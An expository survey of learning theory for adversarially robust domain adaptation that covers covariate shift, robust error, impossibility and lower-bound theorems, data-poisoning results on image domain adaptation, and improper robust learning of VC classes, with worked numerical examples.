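# Hardness of robust learning under distribution shift, and what it implies for adversarially robust domain adaptation

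## Learning for a new domain whose inputs can be perturbed

Adversarially robust domain adaptation is the problem of training a classifier on labelled examples from one setting so that it works in another, even when an adversary makes small changes to its inputs. It combines two older problems in machine learning. Domain adaptation deals with the change of setting. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, give the example of a spam filter that learns from a user's corporate mailbox and then mistakes private mail for spam on the same user's personal computer. Adversarial robustness deals with deliberate changes to inputs, such as an alteration to an image that no person would notice but that changes a neural network's answer.

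Domain adaptation and adversarial robustness each have a large theory, but the theory of the joint problem is less developed, and in practice the problem remains unsolved. In *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025) attacked five existing adaptation methods on four benchmarks, and accuracy on the new domain fell sharply for all of them. *A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes robustness in this setting as a significant challenge. Theorists study how many examples and how much computing time the task requires, and when it is impossible however much of either is available, but their answers depend heavily on definitions.

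### Source, target and shift

The *source* is the distribution that supplies the labelled training data, and the *target* is the distribution whose inputs the trained classifier has to handle. In *unsupervised domain adaptation*, the learner (the training algorithm) receives labelled examples from the source but only unlabelled ones from the target. For example, it might receive sorted office mail and unsorted private mail.

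Source labels are useful for the target only if the two distributions are related. The usual assumption is *covariate shift*, which means that source and target differ in how often inputs occur but share the same labeling rule. For example, a message that counts as spam at the office also counts as spam at home, and only the mix of messages differs.

The *density ratio* at an input is how many times more likely that input is under the target than under the source. Its largest value, B, measures how far the mix of inputs changes. If B is 10, a region that holds 1% of the source holds at most 10% of the target, so under covariate shift a classifier that errs on 1% of source inputs errs on at most 10% of target inputs. If the target has inputs in a region where the source has none, B is infinite and no source labels come from that region.

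A common remedy for covariate shift is importance weighting, which multiplies each source example's training error by the density ratio at that input so that the weighted source sample resembles the target. The learner must first estimate this ratio, which *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) identifies as a core difficulty. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) treats ratios with no finite maximum. Some papers, such as *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015), instead use the ratio of source to target. The favourable condition is then that the ratio stays away from zero, which is roughly the condition that B is finite.

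### Perturbations and robust error

A *perturbation map* U gives, for each input x, the set U(x) of altered inputs that an adversary may substitute for x. For images, a standard choice of U(x) is every image whose pixel values each differ from those of x by no more than some small amount. The *clean error* of a classifier h is the probability that it misclassifies an unperturbed input. Its *robust error* is the probability that some allowed perturbation gets a label different from the original input's label:

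robust error of h = Pr[ there is a z in U(x) with h(z) ≠ y ],

where x is a random input and y its label. When U(x) contains x itself, as it normally does, robust error is at least as large as clean error.

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) compares two definitions of robust error. The first, the formula above, holds the classifier to the label of the *original* input, so even the correct labelling rule can have positive robust error if inputs lie close to its boundary. In the paper's extreme example, the label is the parity of a set of bits. Flipping one bit always changes the correct answer, so the correct rule has a robust error of 1. The second definition holds the classifier to the correct label of the *altered* input. The correct rule then always has zero error, but a learner cannot compute this error from its sample because the altered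 inputs are unlabelled. Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the second definition and prove that, without assumptions about the distribution, no non-trivial class of classifiers is robustly learnable under it from a sample of reasonable size, even when the adversary may change only one bit. This does not contradict the positive results of 2026, which concern the first definition. From here on, robust error means the formula above unless a definition is named.

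### Classes of classifiers and kinds of learner

Learning theory measures difficulty relative to a class of classifiers that the learner competes with. The size of the class matters less than its flexibility, which is usually measured by the *VC dimension* d, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, thresholds on a line label points 1 to the right of some cut and 0 to the left. They can give a single point either label, but with two points, no threshold can label the left one 1 and the right one 0, so d is 1. For half-planes in the plane, d is 3.

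A problem is *realizable* if some classifier in the class has zero error, which in robust learning means zero robust error. The *agnostic* setting doesn't assume this, and the learner tries to come close to the best classifier in the class. A *proper* learner must output a member of the class, while an *improper* learner may output something else, such as a majority vote of several members.

The most natural robust learner is *robust empirical risk minimization* (RERM). It chooses the classifier in the class with the fewest robust errors on the training sample, where a robust error is an example x for which the classifier mislabels any point in U(x). Adversarial training, the main practical defence, searches for a damaging perturbation of each training example and trains the network on it. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, treats adversarial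 training as a heuristic version of RERM.

Whether a learner is proper or improper matters little in ordinary learning, because picking the class member with the fewest training errors is close to optimal, but it matters a great deal when inputs can be perturbed. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proves that no proper learner can robustly learn a certain class of VC dimension 1, however many examples it gets. A claim that a class is hard to learn robustly therefore needs to specify whether it covers all learners or only proper ones.

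### A worked example

Let inputs be numbers between 0 and 1, let the true label be 1 above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and let the adversary move a point by at most 0.05. The source has mass only on [0, 0.3] and [0.7, 1]. The target spreads 10% of its mass uniformly over each of the bands [0.3, 0.4] and [0.6, 0.7], and puts the remaining 80% where the source has mass. The labelling rule is the same in both domains, so this is covariate shift. The target-to-source density ratio is infinite on the two bands.

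Suppose the learner outputs the threshold 0.35. This threshold makes no errors on the source, even under attack, because the adversary can push an input at 0.3 no further than 0.35, which still gets label 0, and inputs at 0.7 or above stay far above the threshold. On the target, inputs between 0.35 and 0.4 have true label 0 but get label 1. They make up half of the band from 0.3 to 0.4, which holds 10% of the mass, so the clean error is 5%. The adversary can also push every input between 0.3 and 0.35 over the threshold, so the whole band is misclassified and the robust error is 10%.

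| Threshold | Robust error on the source | Clean error on the target | Robust error on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0 | 5% | 10% |
| 0.38 | 0 | 2% | 7% |
| 0.42 | 0 | 0 | 3% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

RERM on source data could return any row of this table, because every threshold from 0.35 to 0.65 has zero robust error on the source. More source examples would not narrow that range. The classifier with threshold 0.42 makes no errors on clean target inputs, so testing on them would not reveal that 3% of the target is still open to attack.

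Unlabelled target inputs reveal the two bands and the empty gap between 0.4 and 0.6. If the learner also assumes that some threshold has zero robust error on the target, it can conclude that the cut lies in the gap, at least 0.05 from either edge, and any such cut is correct. Without that assumption, the data fit a true boundary at 0.35 equally well, and adaptation can be impossible even when inputs are not perturbed.

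A small change to the source makes the problem much easier. If the source had put 2% of its mass on the two bands, distributed within them as in the target, B would be 10. The threshold 0.35 would then misclassify 0.5% of source inputs, or about ten in a sample of two thousand, and RERM would reject it.

### A perturbation is itself a shift

An adversary who moves inputs changes the distribution that the classifier faces. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog (2022) show that, for two-class problems, a classifier's robust error equals its largest clean error over all distributions that the adversary can produce by moving each input a distance of at most ε without changing its label. At least one of these distributions attains the maximum.

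The proof starts with the region A where the classifier outputs 1. An input with label 0 contributes to the robust error exactly when it lies within ε of A. If an adversary moves all such inputs into A, and moves label-1 inputs within ε of the other region into that region, the clean error on the resulting distribution equals the original robust error. No adversary can cause more error, because the remaining inputs are too far from the wrong region to reach it. Most of the technical work is showing that these moves form a measurable map. In the worked example, shifting the target inputs between 0.3 and 0.35 to the right by 0.05 gives the worst distribution for the threshold 0.35, with a clean error of 10%.

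The joint task involves two successive shifts, first from the source to the target and then from the target to the distribution the adversary produces. The target is one fixed distribution, and the learner has a sample of its inputs. The adversary's distribution stays close to the target, but the adversary chooses it after seeing the classifier. Against the threshold 0.65, for example, the best attack shifts the upper band to the left instead. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) explains that standard learning theory does not apply directly because it assumes a fixed test distribution, while the adversary's distribution depends on the classifier.

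The adversary's shift can also break the covariate shift assumption. If the adversary's reach in the example grows from 0.05 to 0.12, it can move a target input x between 0.36 and 0.4, which has label 0, to x + 0.12. It can move the input x + 0.24, which lies between 0.6 and 0.64 and has label 1, to the same point. A classifier gives that point only one label, so it is wrong about one of the two inputs. Each of the two intervals holds 4% of the target, so every classifier has a robust error of at least 4%. Pydi and Jog state the general condition that zero robust error requires the two classes to lie at least 2ε apart, which is 0.24 here. The classes are only 0.2 apart on the target, but they are 0.4 apart on the source, where the same adversary cannot force any errors.

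### What a hardness result can show

Researchers use the word "hard" for results of different strength. A *statistical lower bound* is a proof that no learner succeeds with fewer than a certain number of examples, even with unlimited computing time. Gourdeau and colleagues give a simple example, using the alternative definition of robust error. Inputs are strings of bits, the label is either the first bit or the second, and the distribution produces only strings in which those two bits agree. Every sample therefore has the same label under both rules, and more data of the same kind cannot help the learner tell them apart. When the adversary flips one of the two bits, the rules disagree, so any classifier's robust errors against the two rules add up to at least 1, and its robust error against one of them is at least one half.

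A *computational lower bound* is a proof that no fast learner succeeds, although a slow one might. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, illustrates this gap with a hidden clique, a group of k vertices, all connected to each other, planted in an otherwise random network of n vertices. Exhaustive search can find the clique once k exceeds about 2 log₂ n, while the known fast algorithms need k to be of the order of √n. For a million vertices, these thresholds are about 40 and about 1,000. Wein labels the range below the first threshold "impossible", the range between them "hard", and the range above the second "easy". Proofs exist for the impossible and easy ranges, but nobody knows whether a fast algorithm exists for the hard range. Computational lower bounds therefore tend to be conditional. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), most of those in statistics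 work by reduction from another problem that researchers generally accept as hard.

A large upper bound on the number of examples proves neither kind of hardness. It shows that some algorithm succeeds with that many examples, but the algorithm may be wasteful or the analysis loose. For robust learning, the best general upper bound from 2019 until 2026 was exponential in the VC dimension, but only because of how it was proved. In 2026 Montasser proved a bound linear in the VC dimension for the realizable setting, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently matched the rates of ordinary learning in both the realizable and the agnostic setting.

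In *On the Hardness of Robustness Transfer*, Deng, Mahdavi and colleagues (2023) show for linear models that a complexity term in their upper bound on target error is always larger with an adversary than without, which they interpret as intrinsic hardness. The result is suggestive, but a larger term in an upper bound doesn't prove that the error itself must be larger.

High robust error on a target can have four causes, and more examples of the same kind would address only one of them. Clean adaptation may have failed already, as with the threshold 0.35, where half of the robust error occurs even without perturbation. The target may allow no robust classifier, as with the adversary who can reach 0.12. The sample may be too small. Or the data may suffice to identify a good classifier, but finding it may take an infeasible amount of computation.

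### Carrying lower bounds over to the joint task

If U(x) contains only x, the adversary cannot change the input, and the joint task becomes ordinary domain adaptation. If source and target coincide, it becomes robust learning on one distribution. A method that handled every instance of the joint task would also handle these special cases, so a lower bound for either one is also a lower bound for the joint task. Hanneke and Shaeiri use the same kind of argument to show that their sample bounds are optimal. They set U(x) = {x}, which reduces robust learning to ordinary learning, so lower bounds for ordinary learning also apply to robust learning in general.

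A learner in the joint task also has unlabelled target inputs, so a lower bound for robust learning carries over only if it still holds when the learner gets extra unlabelled data. If shift alone can force 1,000 examples and perturbation alone can force 5,000, then some instance of the joint task needs at least 5,000. This doesn't show that any instance needs 6,000, the sum, or 5 million, the product. Proving that the sample requirements add or multiply requires constructing instances in which shift and perturbation are both present and make each other worse.

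They can also work against each other. In the worked example, a learner that fits only clean source labels may choose any threshold from 0.3 to 0.7, and the worst choice has a clean target error of 10%. Requiring robustness on the source narrows the range to between 0.35 and 0.65 and halves the worst-case error to 5%. Training against an adversary with a reach of 0.1 narrows the range to between 0.4 and 0.6 and eliminates the clean target error. Deng and colleagues prove a similar result: with a large enough perturbation budget, small robust error on the source nearly guarantees small clean error on the target. But *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) finds that perturbations can either improve or damage a classifier's performance under shift, depending on how separable the features are and how strong the spurious correlations in the training data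 are.

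## Why adaptation can fail with no adversary

A learner can fail on the target even if nobody perturbs its inputs, and it then also fails at the joint task of adapting robustly. A bound from 2010 separates the ways a learner can go wrong by relying on source data, and most later theory either builds on that bound or is an attempt to get around it.

### The classical bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that every classifier h in a given class satisfies

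target error of h ≤ source error of h + discrepancy + λ.

The *discrepancy* is the largest gap, over pairs of classifiers in the class, between the pair's disagreement rates on the source and on the target. Robust adaptation has an adversarial version of this quantity. The *joint error* λ is the smallest sum of source and target error that one classifier in the class can reach.

The proof uses the triangle inequality for classification. If two rules give an input different labels, any third rule must differ from at least one of them on that input. Let h* be the classifier that attains λ.

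1. On the target, h errs only where h* errs or where h and h* disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus the disagreement between h and h* on the target.
2. Both h and h* belong to the class, so they disagree on the target at most as often as on the source, plus the discrepancy.
3. On the source, h and h* disagree only where one of them errs, so their disagreement there is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*.

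Adding these up gives the bound, since the two errors of h* sum to λ.

In the earlier worked example, the thresholds 0.3 and 0.7 never disagree on the source but disagree on the 20% of target inputs that lie in the two bands without source data. If the rest of the target has the same shape as the source, no other pair has a larger difference between its source and target disagreement rates, so the discrepancy is 0.2. The threshold 0.5 is correct everywhere, so λ is 0. For any threshold with no source errors, the bound therefore limits the target error to 20%, but the true worst case is 10% because a single threshold can't get both bands wrong.

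Ben-David and colleagues also derive a bound with the total variation distance, which compares the two distributions on every measurable set. They prefer the discrepancy because total variation includes differences on sets where no classifier in the class could err, and because no one can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. The discrepancy compares the distributions only on sets where two classifiers in the class disagree, which are intervals for thresholds. If the class has VC dimension d, a learner can use m unlabelled inputs from each domain to estimate the discrepancy to within an error of order √(d log m / m), whatever the distributions are. In practice, the learner trains a classifier to tell source and target inputs apart and converts its error into an estimate of the discrepancy, although finding the best such classifier is intractable for most useful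 classes.

The learner can therefore estimate the source error and the discrepancy from its data, but not λ, because λ includes the error of h* on the target, which cannot be measured without target labels. If λ is large, no classifier in the class does well in both domains, and Ben-David and colleagues conclude that minimizing source error cannot be expected to find a good target classifier. To use the bound as a guarantee, one has to assume that λ is small.

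### Covariate shift does not replace either term

The bound holds for a learner that trains on source data and ignores the target. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that, even with unlabelled target inputs and under covariate shift, no algorithm can in general guarantee low target error when only the discrepancy or only λ is small. In either case, for any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling rule makes the target error at least one half with probability at least one half.

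The counterexample for small discrepancy uses 2,000 points on a line, numbered from left to right. The source is uniform over the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the target is uniform over the even-numbered points. The classifiers are thresholds. Any two thresholds disagree on a run of consecutive points, which contains equal numbers of odd and even points or one more of either, so the discrepancy is 0.001.

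The target labels could be all 0 or all 1. If they are all 0, the classifier that always outputs 0 is perfect in both domains, and λ is 0. If they are all 1, any threshold that lowers the target error raises the source error by about as much, and λ is 0.999. Covariate shift holds in both cases because no point occurs in both domains, so no point has two labels. The learner also receives the same data in both cases. Whatever classifier it outputs, the target errors in the two cases add up to 1, so in one of them it errs on at least half of the target. The same data are compatible with a λ of 0 and a λ of almost 1, so λ cannot be measured without target labels.

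In an example with small λ, the source puts 97% of its mass on [0, 0.97] with label 0, 2% between 0.97 and 0.99 with label 1, and 1% on the top band, from 0.99 to 1, with label 0. The whole target lies in the top band, on points that alternate with the source points there. If the target labels are all 0, the classifier that always outputs 0 has no target errors and errs on 2% of the source. If they are all 1, the threshold 0.97 has no target errors and errs on 1% of the source. So λ is at most 2% either way, and again the learner can't tell which case it is in. The discrepancy is 0.99, since the thresholds 0.99 and 1 disagree on the whole target but on only 1% of the source.

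Two common methods label the target in opposite ways here. Minimizing source error leads to the threshold 0.97, which labels the whole target 1. Reweighting the source sample to resemble the target puts nearly all the weight on the top band, where the source labels are 0, and leads to a classifier that labels the whole target 0. One method has a target error of 0 and the other has an error of 1, depending on the target labels, which are not available to either method. Ben-David and colleagues use a similar pair of examples to warn that reweighting can make a classifier fail when it would have done well without it.

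Beyond thresholds, the theorem about small discrepancy covers every class of finite VC dimension on an infinite domain, and the theorem about small λ covers half-spaces. By the classical bound, small discrepancy and small λ are sufficient together. Ben-David and colleagues therefore conclude that covariate shift is in a sense irrelevant in this setting, because it can't replace either condition and adds nothing when both hold. These results concern guarantees that must cover every problem meeting the conditions, so a particular problem with a large discrepancy may still be easy.

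### A density ratio of 2 is not enough

In both counterexamples, the source and the target have no points in common, which is an obvious objection. Ben-David and colleagues reply that one can give each missing point a very small weight, but then the density ratio becomes enormous. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) proves a lower bound that is not open to this objection, and *Learning with non-Standard Supervision* (Urner, 2013) gives the full proof.

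In one example, the domain has n points, some half of which have label 1 and the rest label 0. The source is uniform over all n points, and the target is uniform over one of the halves. Each target point is twice as likely under the target as under the source, so B is 2. The class contains only the constant classifiers 0 and 1, one of which is perfect on the target. The discrepancy is 0 because the two classifiers disagree on every input in both domains. With a single labelled target example, the learner would know which classifier to choose.

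Without one, it needs a lot of data. Suppose that the learner must reach target error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where ε + δ is at most 1/4. Urner proves that no learner can do this on every such problem unless

labelled source examples + unlabelled target examples ≥ √(n ln 2) − 1.

For a million points, the bound is √693,147 ≈ 832.6, so the learner needs at least 832 examples. For a billion points, it needs at least 26,327. If the inputs are 100-bit strings, n is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ and the bound is about 9 × 10¹⁴. The VC dimension of the class is 1 throughout, so no formula in terms of VC dimension, accuracy and density ratio can give a sufficient sample size for this setting. Relaxing the requirement to ε + δ = 0.4 doesn't help much, since the learner still needs at least 472 examples for a million points.

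The proof uses the birthday problem: in a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. The labelled source sample shows which half some points belong to, and the unlabelled target sample shows some points of the target's half. The learner can connect the two only if the same point appears in both samples. That point's label is then the label of the entire target. If all the sampled points are different, the target sample looks the same whichever half it came from. If k points are drawn uniformly from m, the chance that they are all different is at least e^(−k²/m) for k up to m/2, so repetitions are unlikely until k is of the order of √m.

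To turn this into a statement about every algorithm, Urner uses a problem about telling distributions apart. Given one sample from distribution P, one from distribution Q, and a third from either P or Q, the task is to say which distribution the third came from. P and Q are uniform over disjoint halves of the domain. To solve this with an adaptation algorithm, one labels the P sample 0 and the Q sample 1, mixes them by coin flips into a source sample, and uses the third sample as the target sample, holding back one point. The resulting classifier's label for that point gives the answer. This answer is wrong with probability at most ε + δ, so an adaptation algorithm that worked with fewer examples would solve a problem that the birthday calculation shows is unsolvable.

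A simple learner comes close to the lower bound in this construction. It looks for a point that occurs in both samples and outputs that point's label everywhere, or guesses if it finds none. With s labelled source examples, t unlabelled target examples and n points in the domain, the chance of finding none is about e^(−st/n). If n is a million and s and t are both 833, that chance is about one half, so the learner is wrong about a quarter of the time. It uses 1,666 examples in total, twice the lower bound. Only the product of s and t matters, so 100 source examples and about 6,930 target examples do equally well.

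#### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that some classifier is perfect on the target, but not that it is perfect on the source. Half of the source has each label, so each constant classifier has a source error of 1/2, and λ is 1/2 even though the discrepancy is 0. The classical bound is then 1/2 + 0 + 1/2 = 1, which is no guarantee. If one constant were perfect on both domains, a single source example would identify it.

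The source would be realizable under a larger class that included every possible labelling rule, that is, every way to split the domain into two equal halves. But that class has VC dimension n/2, so it gives no reason to expect a small sample to suffice. The theorem therefore does not contradict the positive results on learning with a bounded density ratio, which rely on a class that also fits the source.

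Knowing the density ratio at every point would also remove the difficulty. The ratio is 2 on the target's half and 0 on the other half, so importance weighting would discard every source example with the wrong label. Estimating the ratio is what requires so many examples. Urner draws the same conclusion about importance weighting in general, that without further assumptions, a useful estimate of the pointwise ratio requires a prohibitively large sample.

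However, most of the data can be unlabelled. Ben-David and Urner show that the number of labelled source examples can shrink to the usual dependence on VC dimension if the unlabelled target sample is large enough. The algorithm discards every source example whose point does not occur in the target sample, then picks a classifier from the class that fits the rest. The remaining points all belong to the target, where some classifier in the class is assumed to be perfect. Urner shows that 2n ln(3n/δ)/ε unlabelled inputs are sufficient. For a million points with ε = δ = 0.1, this is about 344 million, far more than the square-root lower bound, but the result covers every class of finite VC dimension, not just the class of two constant classifiers.

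Unlabelled target data can even be necessary if the learner must be proper. Urner's example has three points on a line, labelled 1, 0 and 1 in order, each with probability 1/3 under the source. The target puts probability 1/2 on the middle point and 1/2 on one of the end points. A half-space can label either of these pairs correctly, but not all three points. A proper learner, which must output a half-space here, therefore risks an error of at least 1/2 on one of the two possible targets if it sees only source data, however many examples it has. An improper learner can memorize the three labels, and a proper one needs only enough unlabelled target inputs to see which end point occurs.

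#### Smooth labelling rules

Real labels are rarely as arbitrary as a random split of the domain into halves, and nearby inputs usually have the same label. We can express this by requiring the labelling rule to be *L-Lipschitz*, which means that the labels of two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between them. Inputs with opposite labels must then be at least 1/L apart.

This assumption helps only in low dimension. In the unit cube [0, 1]^d (where d is now the number of coordinates, not the VC dimension), a grid with spacing 1/L has (L + 1)^d points. The rule can label these points in any way, because no two are closer than 1/L. Urner places the finite construction on this grid and obtains the same lower bound with n replaced by (L + 1)^d. With L = 9 and six coordinates, the grid has a million points, and the learner again needs 832 examples. With twelve coordinates it needs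 about 830,000, and with twenty about 8 billion. Each extra coordinate multiplies the requirement by √10, or about 3.2.

Both distributions in this construction are supported on the grid, and their labels vary as fast as the smoothness assumption allows. A guarantee for high-dimensional data must assume more than smoothness to rule out such cases, for example that a known hypothesis class fits both domains or that the two label classes form well-separated clusters.

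### Matching features can match the wrong classes

Many practical methods try to remove the shift by learning a representation, a map from inputs to features under which source and target look alike. They train this map together with a classifier on the features, minimizing source error plus a measure of the difference between the two feature distributions. The classical bound motivates this objective because it contains both quantities. But changing the representation also changes λ, which the objective omits.

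In *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021) prove a lower bound that makes the danger explicit. A representation induces a labelling rule on the features for each domain, namely the average label of the inputs that it sends to a given feature. Call the disagreement between these two rules, measured on the target, the *label mismatch*. Then

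target error ≥ label mismatch − source error − distance between the feature distributions,

where the distance is the total variation distance, or L1 distance, between the two feature densities. This is the triangle inequality again. The mismatch is at most the target error plus the disagreement between the classifier and the source's rule on target features, and that disagreement is at most the source error plus the distance.

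If training drives the source error and the distance to zero, the target error equals the label mismatch, which the learner can't observe. This mismatch can be large even when the inputs satisfy covariate shift. For example, a representation can map a source image of a 3 and a target image of an 8 to the same feature, even though every image has a single correct label.

Mehra and colleagues illustrate this with clusters of points in a plane that a method must project onto a line. In one arrangement, the best projection lines up the correct clusters and the target error is 0. In another, the inputs are the same but the target labels are flipped, so the method finds the same projection, with no source error and perfectly matched features, and gets every target label wrong. The two domains have different labelling rules here, so this is not covariate shift. In a third, two projections achieve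 the same value of the training objective and nothing in the data favours either, but one gives a small target error and the other a large one.

They then tested whether a small amount of mislabelled data could push practical methods toward the wrong match. They added images to the source training data, equal in number to 10% of the target sample, and gave each digit the label of the next one. This is *data poisoning*, an attack on the training data, whereas the rest of this subject concerns perturbations of test inputs. The table shows target accuracy when the source is SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and the target is MNIST (handwritten digits). DANN and CDAN train features to confuse a second network that tries to identify the domain. MCD uses disagreement between two classifiers to align the domains, and SSL adds a side task such as predicting how far an image has been rotated.

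| Method | Clean source data | Mislabelled source images added | Mislabelled target images added |
|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 78.1% | 70.3% | 1.5% |
| CDAN | 79.2% | 73.7% | 12.3% |
| MCD | 96.2% | 85.9% | 1.0% |
| SSL | 66.9% | 62.0% | 0.3% |

Mislabelled target images did severe damage, while the harm from mislabelled source images was limited because correctly labelled ones outnumbered them. On a related pair of digit datasets, plots of the features learned by DANN and CDAN show each target class aligned with the wrong source class. On Office-31, a set of photographs of office objects, accuracy typically fell by 20 percentage points or more. Mehra and colleagues attribute this drop being smaller than on the digits to the features, which came from a network already trained on a much larger image collection.

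I would not read the last column as a measure of how often feature matching fails by itself.

An attacker who adds target images with false labels gives the learner false evidence about the target, and even a classifier trained without adaptation would presumably learn those labels. A subtler version of the attack blends a faint target image into each mislabelled source image. With a 10% blend, in adapting from MNIST to USPS postal digits, MCD's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 6.8%, while CDAN's fell only from 93.9% to 92.1%. The methods differ in how easily they learn a wrong match, but the lower bound applies to all of them.

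Adaptation can fail even when a good representation exists, because the learner still has to find it. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) assumes that some map in a known collection preserves the source labels, brings every target input close to source inputs, and pairs inputs that have the same label. The learner can use source data to test whether a map preserves the source labels, and unlabelled target data to test whether it brings the domains together, but it cannot use either to test whether paired inputs have the same label. If some map in the collection passes both tests but pairs inputs with different labels, then for every learner there is a target labelling, consistent with all the assumptions, on which that learner fails even with arbitrarily large samples.

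A limited number of target labels can then be enough to choose the right map, with the source data providing the rest of the information needed. This assumes that a good map exists. *Rural Readiness* (2026) studies a different setting, in which an adversary chooses the domains. There, in the worst case, labelled target examples do not reduce the amount of source data needed until there are enough of them to learn the target directly.

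### How hard is a typical problem?

Impossibility theorems show that a learner fails on some labelling rule, but such rules might be rare. In *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) instead measure a learner by its average target error over problems drawn from a known prior, which is a probability distribution over combinations of source, target and shared labelling rule.

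The optimal learner uses the data to update the prior by Bayes' rule, then gives each target input the label with the highest posterior probability. Its error is the probability that this label is wrong, averaged over target inputs. Dong and colleagues also define *posterior target label uncertainty*, the entropy of the label's posterior distribution, averaged over target inputs. For two labels, it ranges from 0 bits, when the data determine every target label, to 1 bit, when both labels are equally likely for every target input.

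In the worked example with two bands, suppose that the true cut is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, regardless of the target distribution. Unlimited source data narrow it down to between 0.3 and 0.7. An input at 0.38 then has label 1 with probability 20%, so the optimal learner labels it 0. It uses the threshold 0.5 and has an average target error of 2.5%, and the uncertainty is about 0.1 bits. If the learner instead knows in advance that the cut always lies in a gap in the target distribution, the unlabelled inputs determine every label in the bands, and both the error and the uncertainty drop to 0. The two distributions are the same in both cases, and only the learner's knowledge of how they relate to the labels differs.

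Dong and colleagues prove that high uncertainty implies high error. For two labels, if U is the uncertainty in bits and e* is the optimal learner's error on the observed data, every learner's error is at least U²/4 + e*². In the example, this gives only about 0.3%, well below the true minimum of 2.5%. The bound cannot exceed e*, since it also applies to the optimal learner, so it is useful mainly when U is easier to estimate than e*. Another version uses the average entropy over the target sample and does not require knowing the full target distribution. With k > 2 labels, the bound is (U − 1)/log₂(k − 1), which is informative only if U exceeds one bit.

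This analysis shows that almost every problem in Ben-David and Urner's construction is hard for a learner with too few examples, not just those with a few rare labelling rules. Suppose that every split of the domain into halves is equally likely, and that either half is equally likely to be the target. Until some point occurs in both samples, the posterior for the target's label stays close to 50:50. The uncertainty is then close to 1 bit, the optimal error is close to 1/2, and the lower bound, 1/4 + 1/4, is nearly exact.

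Conversely, a problem that looks hopeless by the older measures can be easy. In one example from Dong and colleagues, the source lies on a vertical line segment and the target on a parallel segment at an unknown height. The true boundary is a line through the middle of both segments. The discrepancy is 1, its largest possible value, and the density ratio is infinite. Yet the optimal error with unlimited data is 0, because one labelled source example shows which side of the boundary has label 1, and the unlabelled target inputs show where the middle of their segment is.

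Difficulty can also depend on the direction of transfer. The discrepancy can't reflect this because it is the same in both directions. Dong and colleagues place two domains on a circle so that every possible boundary crosses the first domain and misses the second. Labels from the first domain reveal where the boundary is, and the optimal learner makes no errors on the second. In the reverse direction, the labels give no information about where the boundary is, and the optimal learner errs on 25% of target inputs on average.

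These calculations all require the prior, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners often can't specify one precisely. They expect this to be feasible in some cases, for example when related graphical models describe the two domains. If the prior is wrong, the computed uncertainty can be close to zero even when the classifier mislabels much of the target, and unlabelled target data may not reveal the mistake.

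## How many more examples robustness needs on one distribution

When the source and target distributions are the same, the joint task differs from ordinary learning only in having an adversary. In the realizable setting, an ordinary learner needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples to reach clean error ε with probability 1 − δ, where d is the VC dimension of the class. Until 2026, the best general guarantee for robust error required far more examples. The best guarantee now requires the same number up to a constant factor, but only for improper learners and only when robust error is measured against the original input's label.

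### A class of VC dimension 1 that defeats robust training

The restriction to improper learners comes from a construction in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*. The construction starts with 3,000 inputs, all labeled 1, whose perturbation sets do not overlap. For each subset of 1,000 inputs, the class contains one classifier that outputs 0 at one weak point inside the perturbation set of each input in the subset, and 1 everywhere else. No two classifiers share a weak point, and none of the 3,000 inputs is itself a weak point.

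This class has VC dimension 1. Two weak points of the same classifier always get equal labels, and weak points of two different classifiers never both get 0, so no pair of points can receive all four labelings.

Suppose the data is uniform over 2,000 of the 3,000 inputs, and the learner gets 1,000 examples. One classifier in the class has all its weak points near the 1,000 inputs that never occur, so its robust error is 0. The learner can't identify this classifier, because at least 2,000 inputs are missing from its sample and at least half of those occur in the distribution. A proper learner must output a classifier with 1,000 weak points. Even if it places all of them near inputs missing from the sample, on average at least 500 of those inputs occur in the distribution, so the expected robust error is at least 500/2,000, or 25%.

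RERM fails for this reason. It finds a classifier with no robust errors on the sample, but many classifiers meet that condition and nothing in the data distinguishes the right one. Testing on clean data would not reveal the problem either, because every classifier in the class has a clean error of 0.

A larger sample would be enough to learn this class, so the full proof combines infinitely many such blocks, one for each sample size, and makes the classifiers of each block useless on the others. The combined class still has VC dimension 1. For any proper learner and any sample size, there is a distribution on which some classifier in the class has zero robust error, but the learner's robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

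An improper learner can easily avoid this difficulty by taking a majority vote of any three different classifiers from the block. Each point is a weak point of at most one classifier, so the vote outputs 1 on every perturbation of every input in the block. The vote has zero robust error, even though the robust error of each of the three classifiers may be large.

### The exponential bound of 2019

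Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro also proved that for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation map, some improper learner succeeds by voting.

1. It replaces each training example by all of its perturbations, each with the original label.
2. This set may be infinite, but RERM can return only finitely many classifiers from small subsets of the sample. The learner groups perturbations that all these classifiers label in the same way and keeps one from each group.
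3. It runs boosting, a procedure that adds classifiers one at a time and concentrates on the points that earlier ones got wrong, until the majority vote is correct on every perturbation of every training example.
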